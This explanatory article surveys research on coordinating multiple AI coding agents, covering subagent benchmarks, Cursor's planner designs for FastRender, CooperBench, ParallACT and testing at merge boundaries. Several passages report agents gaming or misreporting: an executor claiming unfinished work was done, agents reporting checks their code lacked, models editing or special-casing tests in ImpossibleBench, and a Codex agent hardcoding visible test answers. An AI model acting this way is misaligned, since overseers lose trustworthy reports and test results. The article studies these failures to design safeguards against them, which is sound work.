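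At least one failure clearly came from the merge. In Voldemort, a data storage system, a programmer merged two branches that differed by 63,413 lines. Nobody had edited one of the branches for 48 days. Git reported no conflict, but the merge damaged a configuration file, and a test that had passed on both branches then failed.

Merging earlier would have prevented many of the problems. In 93% of conflicts, the two branches would have merged cleanly and passed their tests at an earlier point. *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks* (Brun, Holmes and colleagues, 2013), a more thorough analysis, reports that textual conflicts lasted about three days on average before someone resolved them.

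### Three products with and without subagents

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* is the largest study of what goes wrong between agents. It ran three coding agents on 354 tasks, once with subagents available and once without, for 2,124 runs in all. Codex used GPT-5.4, Claude Code used Claude Opus 5, and Kimi Code used Kimi K3. The table gives the share of tasks each one solved completely, first without subagents and then with them.

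| Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a reported issue (SWE-bench Verified) | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| Translating code to another language (RepoZero) | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| Building a library from a specification (NL2Repo) | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |
| Long series of dependent changes (LoopsBench) | 21% → 25% | 7% → 21% | 25% → 25% |

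No product completely solved a ProgramBench task. Subagents lowered Claude Code's score by 24 points on the short bug fixes but raised it by 14.3 points on LoopsBench, which has the longest tasks. That gain amounts to four of 28 tasks, each run once with subagents and once without, so it is much less certain than the loss. Over all the tasks, Claude Code and Kimi Code did significantly worse with subagents, while Codex's small improvement could be due to chance.

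The runs with subagents used 1.41 to 3.31 times as many tokens as the runs without them, depending on the product, and took longer on average in 14 of the 15 combinations of product and benchmark. Among the 366 cases where a product solved the task both ways, the run with subagents was faster in 28%.

Two annotators independently read each of the 1,062 runs with subagents and compared it with the same product's run without subagents. They recorded 804 coordination failures in 650 runs.

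| Type of failure | Number | Share | Most common form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared state and merging | 267 | 33.2% | Several agents write to the same or related files (213) |
| Managing running agents | 233 | 29.0% | Work starts, ends or returns at the wrong time (166) |
| Dividing the work | 229 | 28.5% | Too many subagents, or too much work for one (166) |
| Context | 75 | 9.3% | A new attempt repeats old work without the earlier findings (25) |

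These counts cover coordination mistakes, some of which did no lasting damage. In one Codex run, the lead agent wrote and built a file called `test5.rs`, and a subagent then replaced it with a version that organised the code differently. The lead agent had to combine the two versions, but the finished program passed its test.

Shared environments caused problems that were harder to trace. The two subagents that rebuilt the same temporary folder were testing Markdown and JSON output. After the JSON agent replaced the folder, the Markdown agent kept testing with the wrong files without detecting the change. In another run, a subagent replaced the machine's copy of Git, so later checks that used Git ran the altered program. Separate worktrees would have protected `test5.rs`, but not the temporary folder or Git.

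Unassigned work accounted for only 16 failures, but it could ruin a run. While rebuilding a Python library called verifiers, Kimi Code's lead agent assigned the parsers, utilities, documentation, examples and a simulated client to five subagents, but assigned the core module to nobody. One subagent reported that the missing code prevented a complete test, and the finished library passed no hidden tests. The missing parts of the Lua interpreter were a milder case of the same error.

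In a Kimi Code run on seqtk, a tool for processing biological sequences, the lead agent divided the work sensibly but managed it badly. It wrote a build script and the code for reading sequences. Then, 17.5 minutes into a 40-minute run, it divided 22 commands among 20 subagents, telling each which files to write and how to use the shared code. But it assumed the subagents had two hours and waited for all of them to finish. Two reported back by minute 27, and the lead agent did nothing with their work. The deadline stopped the other 18, five of which had written code without reporting it. The program could be built, but it lacked several commands, including the main one for transforming sequences, and passed 92 of 440 tests.

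Short time limits probably made such failures more common. After writing to shared files, the two largest groups in the table have 166 failures each, and they mostly involve agents that ran out of time or spent it on the wrong work. On ProgramBench, Claude Code and Kimi Code averaged about 40 minutes per run and passed less than 2% of the tests, with or without subagents. If the seqtk subagents had been given the four hours that Lyu and colleagues allowed, they might have finished, and more failures might then have appeared when their results were combined.

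### Are missing interface contracts rare or hard to see?

An interface contract states what a unit requires from its callers and promises in return. The annotators attributed only five of the 804 failures, or 0.6%, to a missing contract. In one of these, Kimi Code was rebuilding python-fsutil, a library for working with files. One subagent wrote a function that returned a file's permissions as an integer, while another wrote tests that expected a string such as "755". Other tests assumed inputs that the functions didn't accept. The first combined test run had nine failures, and the lead agent had to reconcile the tests with the functions.

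There are reasons to think such mismatches really were rare. Lead agents sometimes wrote the shared code first, as with seqtk, and subagents often worked in one shared folder where they could read each other's code. Many tasks came with a detailed specification or a reference program, which would settle some questions about data in advance.

But the annotators could count a mismatch only if it left a trace in the logs, the code or the test results. The one in python-fsutil showed up because the permissions function had tests and the lead agent ran them on the combined code. When a run ended before anyone had joined the pieces, as with seqtk, a mismatch had little chance to appear. The annotators may also have recorded some missing contracts under other headings. For example, if two agents overwrite each other's files because they never agreed on a format, the overwriting is much easier to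 see than the missing agreement.

Agents fail far more often on tasks designed to require agreement between them. In *CooperBench* (2026), pairs of agents adding features that affected the same or related code succeeded 25% of the time, about half the rate of one agent doing both. *The Specification Gap* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) split the functions in each of 51 small Python programs between two agents. The functions had to share data, but neither agent could see the code that set up the data. One agent was told to store everything in lists, the other in dictionaries, which look up values by name. If one agent stores customers as a list and the other looks for a customer by name, the program fails even if each function is reasonable by itself.

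The merged programs passed 58% of their tests when the agents had full descriptions that named the data structures, and 25% when they had only the functions' names and inputs. A single agent, which could see the setup code and had no opposing instructions, fell from 89% to 56%. So leaving out the descriptions hurt one agent about as much as two, and the pairs scored about 30 points lower than the single agent in both cases. The experiment used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the opposing instructions made disagreement much more likely than usual. It can't establish how often contracts are missing, but the results make it hard to believe that contracts rarely matter, so the five recorded cases are best treated as a minimum.

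In another experiment, Chacón Sartori gave the mismatched code to another agent to merge. When that agent had the full descriptions, the merged programs passed 89% of their tests, the same share as programs written by a single agent. Giving it a list of the detected conflicts didn't help, with or without the descriptions. The conflict list could show that one function used a list and another a dictionary, but only the description specified which one the program needed.

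## Can agents coordinate among themselves, or do they need a planner?

In Chacón Sartori's experiment, one agent stored data in lists and the other used dictionaries, and somebody had to decide which the program needed. Agents might settle such questions by messaging each other. Otherwise, a planner has to settle them. The planner is a person or lead agent who sees the whole task and divides it before the other agents start.

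### Brooks's argument

Programming teams had this coordination problem long before AI. Brooks (1975), in *The Mythical Man-Month*, argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and do it without communicating, as in reaping wheat. If each worker has to coordinate separately with every other, n workers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Five workers form 10 pairs and twenty form 190, so four times as many workers need 19 times as much coordination.

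New workers also need training. In Brooks's example, three people have four months for a job estimated at 12 person-months. After two months they have finished only the first quarter of the job, so nine person-months remain, and the manager adds two people. If one of the original three spends the third month training them, only two people make progress that month. The five people then have one month left to do at least seven person-months of work. Brooks's law generalizes from such cases that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

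The need for training applies least to agents. An agent can read its brief and the relevant code in minutes, and no other agent has to stop work to teach it. But every new session starts without memory, so twenty agents each have to read much the same code. Work that has to happen in order delays agents just as it delays people. The number of pairs that may need to coordinate also matters, but only to the extent that their units depend on each other, so five agents writing the shop's five exporters have almost nothing to discuss.

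With a planner, twenty workers need only twenty lines of communication, instead of the 190 needed to connect every pair. The units can still clash in as many ways as before, but now the planner has to foresee the clashes.

### Equal agents and a locked file

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, first tried to coordinate agents without a planner. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's attempts to have hundreds of agents work on one program, and Lin's later *Towards self-driving codebases* gives more detail.

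The first agents all had equal status and shared a file listing what each was doing. To claim a task, an agent had to take a lock, which was meant to stop other agents from changing the file until it released the lock. Agents held the lock too long, didn't release it, or failed while holding it. Some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

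Lin then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file at any time, and its edit failed only if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing for long periods without improving. Lin's explanation is that no agent was responsible for a hard problem or for the program as a whole.

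Anthropic's sixteen compiler agents had no lead either, but they got much further. They didn't have to wait for a single lock, and the tests and Carlini in effect took the place of a planner. Agents could work on separate failing tests until they reached the Linux kernel, where Carlini had to find a new way to divide the work.

### Planners, workers and a judge

Lin's next version gave the agents different roles. A planner wrote the plan, a lead called the executor assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided at the end of each round whether to run another. This solved many of the coordination problems, but every round lasted as long as its slowest worker. The plan also couldn't change when workers discovered problems.

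So Lin dropped the judge and let the executor do the planning as well. The executor now had to explore the code, plan, assign tasks, check on workers, review their code and merge it. With so many jobs, it paused at random, wrote code itself, assigned only a few narrow tasks and reported that the work was finished when it wasn't.

In the final version, a root planner is responsible for the whole task and writes no code. It can give part of the task to a subplanner, which can divide that part again. Each worker edits its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it reports to the planner that requested the work, including any concerns and any departures from the instructions.

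A layer of subplanners limits how many other agents each agent communicates with. Suppose 20 workers report to five subplanners, four to each, instead of directly to the planner. The number of lines of communication rises from 20 to 25, but no agent has more than five.

Lin also changed the models and the instructions between versions, and didn't run the versions side by side. The account is good evidence of how each design failed, but not of how much the planners helped.

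### The browser

Cursor tested the system by having it build a web browser, FastRender, for about a week without human intervention. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 2,000 agents were running at the busiest point, roughly 300 on each machine. Most commits had no merge conflicts, which Lin attributes to how well the system divided the work.

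Lin let the agents commit code with small errors. When every commit had to be correct, a single typo could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Once small errors were allowed, other agents usually fixed them within a few commits. Lin says such a system also needs a separate, clean version of the code that an agent regularly repairs for release.

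Outsiders soon found that FastRender had no such version. On 16 January, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the browser failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. Cursor fixed the build within days. On 19 January, Willison (2026, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*) built the browser and opened two websites. Both were legible and looked mostly right, with some obvious faults such as a huge plus sign near Google's search button. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while others were still building it.

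Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gave the browser's code 1.3 stars out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimated that a change would take about four times as long as in a good codebase. The architecture got 2.1 stars because the components depend too heavily on each other. Software Improvement Group sells the tool that produced these scores, and Cursor presented the browser as an experiment. Still, if the scores are roughly right, the planners kept agents from editing each other's files but did not keep the parts of the program independent.

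The job may not have needed so many agents either. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes directed a single Codex agent for three days to build a basic browser in 20,000 lines of code, with no outside Rust libraries. FastRender had a larger goal and nobody steered it, so the two projects aren't directly comparable, but one agent was evidently enough to build a browser that displays simple pages.

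### Two agents with compatible features

*CooperBench*, also from January 2026, tests pairs of agents on 652 tasks from 12 open-source libraries. Each agent gets one feature to add and can't see the other's feature or workspace. They can exchange messages, which appear in the recipient's next prompt. The researchers wrote a joint version of the two features to make sure they were compatible. But the researchers' separate versions of the features conflict in 77% of tasks, so the agents usually have to coordinate.

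A pair of agents succeeds if the merged code passes both features' tests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent building both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't significantly change how often the agents succeeded. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, the conflict rate fell from 51.5% to 29.4%. Naming exact files and lines also helped. But two agents can agree on who edits which lines and still write incompatible code. One pair that failed had carefully divided the lines but never discussed which values their code should use.

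The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and sorted them by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring what the partner said | 42% | An agent hears exactly what its partner will add, then works as if that code won't exist |
| Breaking a promise | 32% | An agent reports that it has added a check, but the merged code doesn't contain it |
| Failing to communicate | 26% | An agent asks which approach its partner prefers and gets no answer |

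An agent can't easily tell when its partner has broken a promise, because neither can see the other's files. One suggested remedy is for agents to exchange details that a partner can check, such as the exact first line of a function.

In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this fall would be expected if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. But if two features both work 68.6% of the time and failures are independent, four should all work about 47% of the time, not 30%, so coordination probably did get harder. The effect may be smaller with stronger models. In *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests teams on physical tasks instead of code, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well in teams of four as in teams of two, while weaker models did worse in the larger teams.

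The gap between one agent and two has also narrowed on CooperBench's own tasks. In a May rerun (CooperBench, 2026), two agents with a shared Git repository succeeded in 51% of tasks and one agent in 56%. A team with a lead, a shared task list and shared notes reached 61%, though it took slightly longer than one agent. These rates may be too low, because *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken. That shouldn't much affect the comparison between one agent and two, since both faced the same tasks.

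### Two requests that clash

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, published in November 2026, studies agents that may not know they have a partner, unlike those in CooperBench. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 pairs of requests that two developers might make without knowing about each other.

In the 85 contradictory pairs, both requests change the same code in ways that Git can't combine, although a single version could satisfy both. One pair involves the function that checks whether a variable name is valid in Ansible, a tool for managing servers. The first request is to make it reject accented letters and reserved words such as "True". The second is to add an option to accept names with dots, such as "foo.bar". Two Claude Opus 4.8 agents each wrote a version that passed its own tests, but no way of merging them passed both sets of tests.

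In the 70 complementary pairs, one change produces something the other needs, so the agents must agree on an interface, such as whether a function returns a list or a dictionary.

The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 contradictory and 35 complementary pairs. They merged parallel work in three ways and counted a success if any of the three merged results passed. Costs are relative to one agent given both requests.

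| Arrangement | Contradictory: success | Contradictory: cost | Complementary: success | Complementary: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 1.00 | 86% | 1.00 |
| Lead agent with two subagents | 58% | 1.58 | 77% | 1.18 |
| Taking turns, one turn each | 54% | 1.18 | 77% | 1.12 |
| Taking turns, two turns each | 50% | 1.88 | 80% | 1.49 |
| In parallel, unaware of each other | 16% | 1.17 | 57% | 1.14 |
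| In parallel, told that a peer exists | 26% | 1.14 | 60% | 1.21 |
| In parallel, with messages | 20% | 1.42 | 63% | 1.43 |
| In parallel, with messages at set points | 22% | 1.63 | 71% | 1.43 |
| The same, with a separate inbox for each agent | 32% | 2.23 | 77% | 1.39 |
| In parallel, with messages and the other's request | 56% | 2.74 | 83% | 1.31 |

Taking turns recovered most of the loss at about the same cost as working in parallel. The second agent starts from code that already contains the first agent's change, so it can usually build on that change. Giving each agent a second turn cost much more and had no clear benefit.

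Agents that take turns can also overwrite earlier work. In 23% of contradictory hand-offs, the second agent deleted at least half of the lines the first had added. When this happened, the first request worked in 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Showing agents the edit history doubled overwriting, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs, although the researchers had expected it to prevent the problem. Agents often mistook the earlier edits for a failed attempt at their own task.

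Telling agents that a peer existed made no significant difference. Neither did the basic message channel, which raised costs by about a quarter on contradictory pairs. The version with set points and separate inboxes did significantly better than no contact on contradictory pairs, but it solved about half as many as one agent, at more than twice the cost. With 50 pairs, a gap of two percentage points is a single pair, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

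Poor coding wasn't the main problem. In another experiment, the agents could run the final tests for their own request as they worked. Each agent then passed its own tests in 98% of contradictory pairs of requests, but the merged code passed in only 38%. A single agent given both requests and both sets of tests succeeded in 98%.

### Why messages help so little

Most agents sent a message before they began editing, but they were slow to read the messages they received. Agents never opened about a third of messages, and they read fewer than a quarter before making their first edit. More than a quarter arrived after the recipient had finished. Agents mostly checked for messages at the start and end of their work, so they missed messages that arrived in between.

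Late reading of messages can't be the whole explanation, though. CooperBench put every message into the recipient's next prompt, and the success rate still didn't rise. In ParallACT, 88% of the conversations about contradictory pairs discussed the right piece of code, and 59% reached a concrete agreement. Yet 61% of the runs with an agreement ended in a merge conflict, and only 19% of those passed. Two agents would agree on a design and then both write it into the same function, with different variable names or quotation marks. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, or both avoided the disputed code.

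Settling who would edit that code helped more. When the researchers gave each agent the other's request, word for word, the agents named an owner in 85% of conversations about contradictory pairs. Runs with an owner passed 61% of the time, compared with 29% for runs without one. This arrangement came closer to matching one agent with both requests than any other in which two agents worked in parallel without a lead, but on contradictory pairs it cost 2.74 times as much as the single agent. In 15% of the conversations, one agent took on both requests and the other withdrew, which in effect was the cheaper single-agent solution.

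Xia and colleagues' accurate messages worked much better because the agent had complete information about the other change before it wrote anything.

### What a planner can and can't do

A planner has the same advantage, since it sees all the requests before anyone edits. In ParallACT, the lead agent had to give each request to a subagent and couldn't write any code itself. This setup still did far better than two agents working in parallel without communicating, but no better than one agent doing everything.

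The planner can be an ordinary program rather than an AI model. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) used a small program that gives agents separate parts of the code and sets the merge order in advance. On the study's test cases, this worked better than either leaving agents uncoordinated or warning them once their work overlapped. Vague warnings worked about as well as no warnings.

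One agent is usually the best choice for two related features. A planner makes more sense when the work is too large for one agent, or when the units are separate enough that several agents can save time. Lin's planner also assigned responsibility for the hard parts, which the agents had avoided when they were all equals.

But a planner can become a bottleneck. Lin's executor failed because it had too many jobs at once. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers then had to wait for one agent. Removing it and letting workers resolve their own conflicts worked better. Subplanners reduce the load, but they may miss clashes between their areas.

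A planner's mistakes, and those in its instructions, also reach every worker. FastRender's first version had an architecture that couldn't grow into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification. An instruction to implement the web's technical standards was so vague that agents spent their effort on obscure features. Nobody had told them which outside libraries to avoid, so they used one for page layout in a browser that was supposed to be written from scratch. The instructions for a later run listed the forbidden libraries. Agents with equal status can make the same mistakes, but hundreds of agents are more likely to share a mistake when they all work from one plan. Checking the plan is therefore the easiest way for a person to look for errors.

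Sometimes a planner isn't practical. In a company where thousands of developers each send requests to their own agents, a planner would have to collect every request before any work began. ParallACT argues that this would slow everyone down and create a single point of failure. Making agents take strict turns doesn't scale either, since with 100 agents each might have to wait for 99 others.

A more practical rule is to make agents take turns only when their changes conflict. As in CAID, the second agent to finish would rework its change, starting from the latest main version. The results for taking turns suggest this could work, but ParallACT didn't test turn-taking on agents that had already written their own version.

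Git would trigger the rule in most contradictory cases. Among pairs of changes that worked alone but failed together, 98% of the contradictory ones had a merge conflict. Failures between complementary changes are harder to catch. In 53% of them, the two halves merged without a conflict and broke only because they used different names, inputs or data formats.

Rules can also do some of a planner's work if software enforces them. In Du and colleagues' system, agents propose rules after repeated problems, such as requiring a review of every interface change. Once the team approves a rule, the software applies it to whoever does that job next. New teams without inherited rules produced correct behaviour in 25.4% of test cases. Teams that received the rules as text reached 34.6%, and teams whose software also enforced them reached 41.2%. On 47 CooperBench pairs run with the same model, two agents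 under such rules solved 28 and a lone agent solved 26. That difference is too small to mean much, but two agents no longer did worse than one.

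## What has to be tested when the units are combined?

Git detects textual conflicts, and a compiler may report a call to a function that has been renamed. But a team mostly has to rely on tests to find out whether two cleanly merged units treat a price the same way. Each agent writes tests for its own unit, and these can all pass even when the combined program is wrong.

### Why a unit's own tests are weak evidence

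If the agent building the shop's file parser wrongly assumes that a supplier's prices include tax, the tests it writes will contain the same mistake. Sion and April (2026) argue in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that such tests show only that the code is consistent with the tests.

An agent that reads the specification correctly can still leave parts of it untested. Sion and April had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build and test three small services, five times each. All 15 programs were correct. The researchers ran the tests on versions of the services that each had one of 46 planted faults. The builder's own tests caught 85% of the faults on average, and tests written by a second agent in a fresh conversation caught 95%. The second agent's tests did better on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34.

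In one service, each payment request carries a key so the program can recognise a retry and charge only once. The specification ties the key to the customer. The builder's code did this correctly, but the builder's tests never checked it. In all five runs, they missed a planted fault that tied the key to the login session and a similar fault elsewhere. The second agent's tests caught these two faults in 6 of 10 cases.

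Because the builder's code was always correct, the trial couldn't measure how often the builder and a second agent misread something in the same way. A second agent running another company's model caught no more faults than the builder's own tests did. A fresh conversation may therefore matter more than a different model, but the researchers compared only one pair of models.

Agents also write many tests that check very little. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 reported issues from open-source Python projects. The agents' test files contained more statements that print values than statements that check them. When the researchers asked four models to write more or fewer test files, the number of issues each solved changed by at most 13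 out of 500, which could be due to chance.

Tests can help more if the agent keeps improving them. In *TDD-Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an agent write tests first, then revise both the tests and the code after each run. With GPT-5-mini, it wrote 78% of the requested functions correctly, compared with 61% for a general-purpose agent. The other 22% failed the hidden tests, even though the agent generally stopped only once its code passed the tests it had written. If an agent can revise its own tests while building, its code also needs to be checked with separate tests.

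### How often do tests pass wrong code?

Tests written by human developers also let wrong code through. SWE-bench Verified scores each patch, or proposed code change, with tests from the original fix for the issue. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 passing patches from 30 leading agents. They used an AI model to help add tests for code that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote wrong patches that still passed, and the researchers added tests to reject those too. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or about 20%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

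One of the tasks changed how Django hands a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret", so it passed 25 patches that would fail if someone's settings stored the password as a number.

But some of the 2,184 rejected patches may be correct, because the stronger tests are based on the official fix and can require details that the issue never mentioned. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53, and corrected or removed them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that 53 out of 500 is the share of tasks with a bad new test, not of good patches that the tests rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

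Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, give more reason for doubt. They examined 60 rejected Django patches and concluded that eight were correct. An AI model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in six of the other 52 cases and might not require it in 32, with 14 unclear. No person has checked these judgements, and a behaviour can matter even if the issue doesn't mention it, as with the numeric password. Still, a fifth is probably too high an estimate of the share of passing patches that fail to do what the issue required.

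The original tests can also be too strict. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two AI models compare each task's description with its tests. Both models judged the tests too demanding in 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. For example, one issue required only that a date field not crash when someone enters a huge year, but the test required the exact result "0-0-0". After an AI model loosened the tests on the flagged Verified tasks, 61% of 2,186 patches that had previously failed now passed. This is an upper limit on how many were correct, since looser tests also let some wrong patches through.

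Strict tests can also hold up a merge. In Sion and April's trial, fewer than 1% of the second agent's tests were wrong, but requiring every test to pass before release would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs. Someone has to check whether each disputed test follows from the specification. But an arbitrary detail can be a real requirement where units meet, because another unit depends on it. The team should write that detail into the interface contract and drop tests for details that nobody uses.

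### Tests that look at the boundaries

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much tests of single features miss. Agents built 30 programs, from a small parser to an operating system kernel, using visible tests that mostly covered one feature each. Hidden tests combined the same features. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping results couldn't use columns that its code for joining tables had added. The worst gaps between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size.

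Adding combined tests to the visible ones had mixed results. The gap shrank from 35 points to 9 for the database but grew by 25 points for a C compiler. So a team needs some combined tests that the agents building the software haven't seen.

Several kinds of test can check a boundary, and each has blind spots:

| Kind of test | Boundary errors it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Contract test | Changed interfaces and mismatched data | Rules outside the contract, and units that nobody connected |
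| End-to-end test | Broken rules, missing connections and mismatched data | Anything outside the sequence of steps it follows |
| Differential test | Departures from the reference program, even from unwritten rules | New features, and faults the reference also has |
| Property-based test | Broken rules that only an unusual input or order of events reveals | Rules nobody stated, and inputs it never generates |
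| Mutation test | None directly, but it exposes gaps in the other tests | Steps that are missing from the code |

A *contract test* checks both sides of an interface against the same examples. In the shop's import, an example could be a record for tea at 120 pence. The parser must produce this record from a line containing "£1.20", and the database writer must accept it and save 120. If the agent that built the database writer assumed prices were in pounds, the database writer fails its half of the test before anyone merges the code. Both halves should read the example from one shared file, because someone could change one of two separate copies and not the other.

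Writing a contract down may also lead to better tests. In *Grounding AI Agents in Contracts* (2026), an agent described how existing code should behave and then wrote tests for it. When the description included the rule that a bug had broken, the tests found the bug in 55% of runs, compared with 19% when it didn't. Some of this difference may be because certain bugs are easier both to describe and to test for.

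An *end-to-end test* uses the whole program as a customer or a member of staff would. The order of the steps matters. If the test uploads a price of 80 for tea and then looks it up, the merged shop passes, because the cache is still empty. Only a test that also looks up tea before the upload reveals the stale price. A failure doesn't show which unit caused it, so a team also needs contract tests.

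A *differential test* runs the new program and a reference program on the same input and compares the results. The shop could replay a day of lookups and price changes on its old version, which has no cache, and on the merged one. The old version also has no upload function, so the test would update its prices one at a time, which should give the same result.

Comparing a program with an existing one tests only the inputs that someone tries. Zhao and colleagues tested Carlini's C compiler, which had already passed a large suite of valid test programs from GCC. It also passed over 97% of their hidden tests that combined features in valid programs. But it accepted many invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. GCC rejects these programs, so giving both compilers some invalid code would have revealed the problem.

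A faulty record of the reference program can also mislead agents. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026) describes two cases in which agents rebuilt an app from recorded behaviour. The recording had captured a value on the screen at the wrong moment, and the agents copied the error into the new app.

A *property-based test* states a rule and generates many inputs to try to break it. The rule here is that a lookup always returns the latest price:

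```python
import random

db["tea"] = latest = 100
for _ in range(1000):
    action = random.choice(["look up", "update", "upload"])
    price = random.randint(1, 500)
    if action == "look up":
        assert get_price("tea") == latest
    elif action == "update":
        update_price("tea", price)
        latest = price
    else:
        bulk_update({"tea": price})
        latest = price
```

On the merged code, this test finds the sequence that causes the stale price after about 21 random actions on average, without anyone having to think of that sequence beforehand. The test would never find it if the list of actions left out "upload", so anyone who adds a new way to change prices also needs to add it to the test.

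*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves by planting faults in the program and counting how many the tests catch. For example, if someone deletes the line in `update_price` that clears the cached copy and every test still passes, no test checks that the copy is cleared. At a boundary between units, useful faults include returning pounds instead of pence or leaving out a field. Mutation testing can't reveal the missing line in `bulk_update`, because it can only alter code that exists.

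*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) graded the tests that agents wrote for 165 programs by how many planted faults the tests caught, with an average of 74 faults per program. The agents worked from a detailed specification. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 96% of its tests passing on the correct program, but its tests caught only 55.5% of the faults. Four of the six models caught less than 40%. In one case, a command had to accept several files, and the planted fault made it ignore all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test tried only one file, so it missed the fault.

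These results look much worse than the 85% in Sion and April's trial, but the programs were larger, and the researchers designed the faults to be hard to catch. Most of these faults made only one test in the reference suite fail. The same models, working from the same specifications, wrote programs that passed up to 93% of the reference tests, so agents can often build software they can't test properly.

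### Without a reference program

New software has no older program to compare with, but a team can often compare the program's own results from related runs. Uploading the same price list twice should leave the same prices as uploading it once, and the order of the products shouldn't matter. Exporting all the prices and importing them again should change nothing. These checks, known as metamorphic tests, work without anyone knowing the right price in advance. They can miss an error that affects both runs equally, such as a parser that always adds tax by mistake.

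Another option is a very simple model of the program, such as the variable `latest` in the property-based test above, which tracks the price without a cache or a database. A person should also work out a few expected results by hand from the specification.

An agent that sees the specification and the interface but not the code can write further tests. In Sion and April's trial, tests written this way caught most of the faults. The agent also asked about gaps in the specification that the builder had never asked about. But its tests still need checking. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), no agent wrote reliable checks for more than 63% of the tasks, mainly because the checks added requirements or copied the behaviour of code the agents had seen.

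When Egashira and colleagues let agents run a correct reference program, the agents' tests caught no more faults than without it. The agents mainly struggled to choose what to try.

### A merge routine

Before merging two changes, the team should decide on one set of tests that combines the program's existing tests, the tests for both units and the boundary tests. The existing tests alone may not be enough. Moran (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In nearly two-thirds of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines.

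The routine then has five steps:

1. Discard any edits that the building agents made to these tests.
2. Run the whole set on each change alone and on the merged code, each time in a clean environment.
3. Compare the failures to find their cause, and reject the merge if any required test fails on the merged code.
4. Try inputs that the agents haven't seen.
5. Record the merge separately, so that one command can undo it.

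A test that passes on each change alone but fails on the merged code suggests that the changes conflict. Xia and colleagues counted only such failures to measure interference, but using the same rule to decide whether to merge would be a mistake. The shop's end-to-end test passes with only the upload and fails after the merge, but it also fails with only the cache, because there is no upload function yet. The rule would therefore ignore the failure after the merge and let the stale price through.

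Testing with new inputs matters after every merge, because the agents' own tests missed most of the coupling breaks that Lyu and colleagues traced in team runs. The team can run the random tests with a different seed each time and add new kinds of input, such as an empty file or one with a negative price. It should add any input that reveals a fault to the permanent tests.

Undoing a merge is easiest before other units build on it, so the tests should finish before the next merge starts. Git can restore the old code, but restoring prices that a faulty import has overwritten requires a database backup.

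The building agent also shouldn't be able to change the tests that decide whether its work is acceptable. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered tests to contradict the written task, so an agent could pass only by ignoring the task. Leading models often passed, some by editing the tests and others by writing code that recognised a test's input and returned the expected answer. Blocking edits to the tests stopped only the first method. Hiding the tests stopped almost all of this behaviour, but the agents then did worse on ordinary tasks. Letting an agent stop and report a faulty test reduced GPT-5's pass rate on the altered tests from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Newer models may behave differently.

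In an extreme case from Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a Codex agent that was supposed to write a C compiler used an existing compiler to work out the answers to the visible tests and stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. It is therefore best to let agents read and run most tests, but to keep some hidden and run them at the merge.

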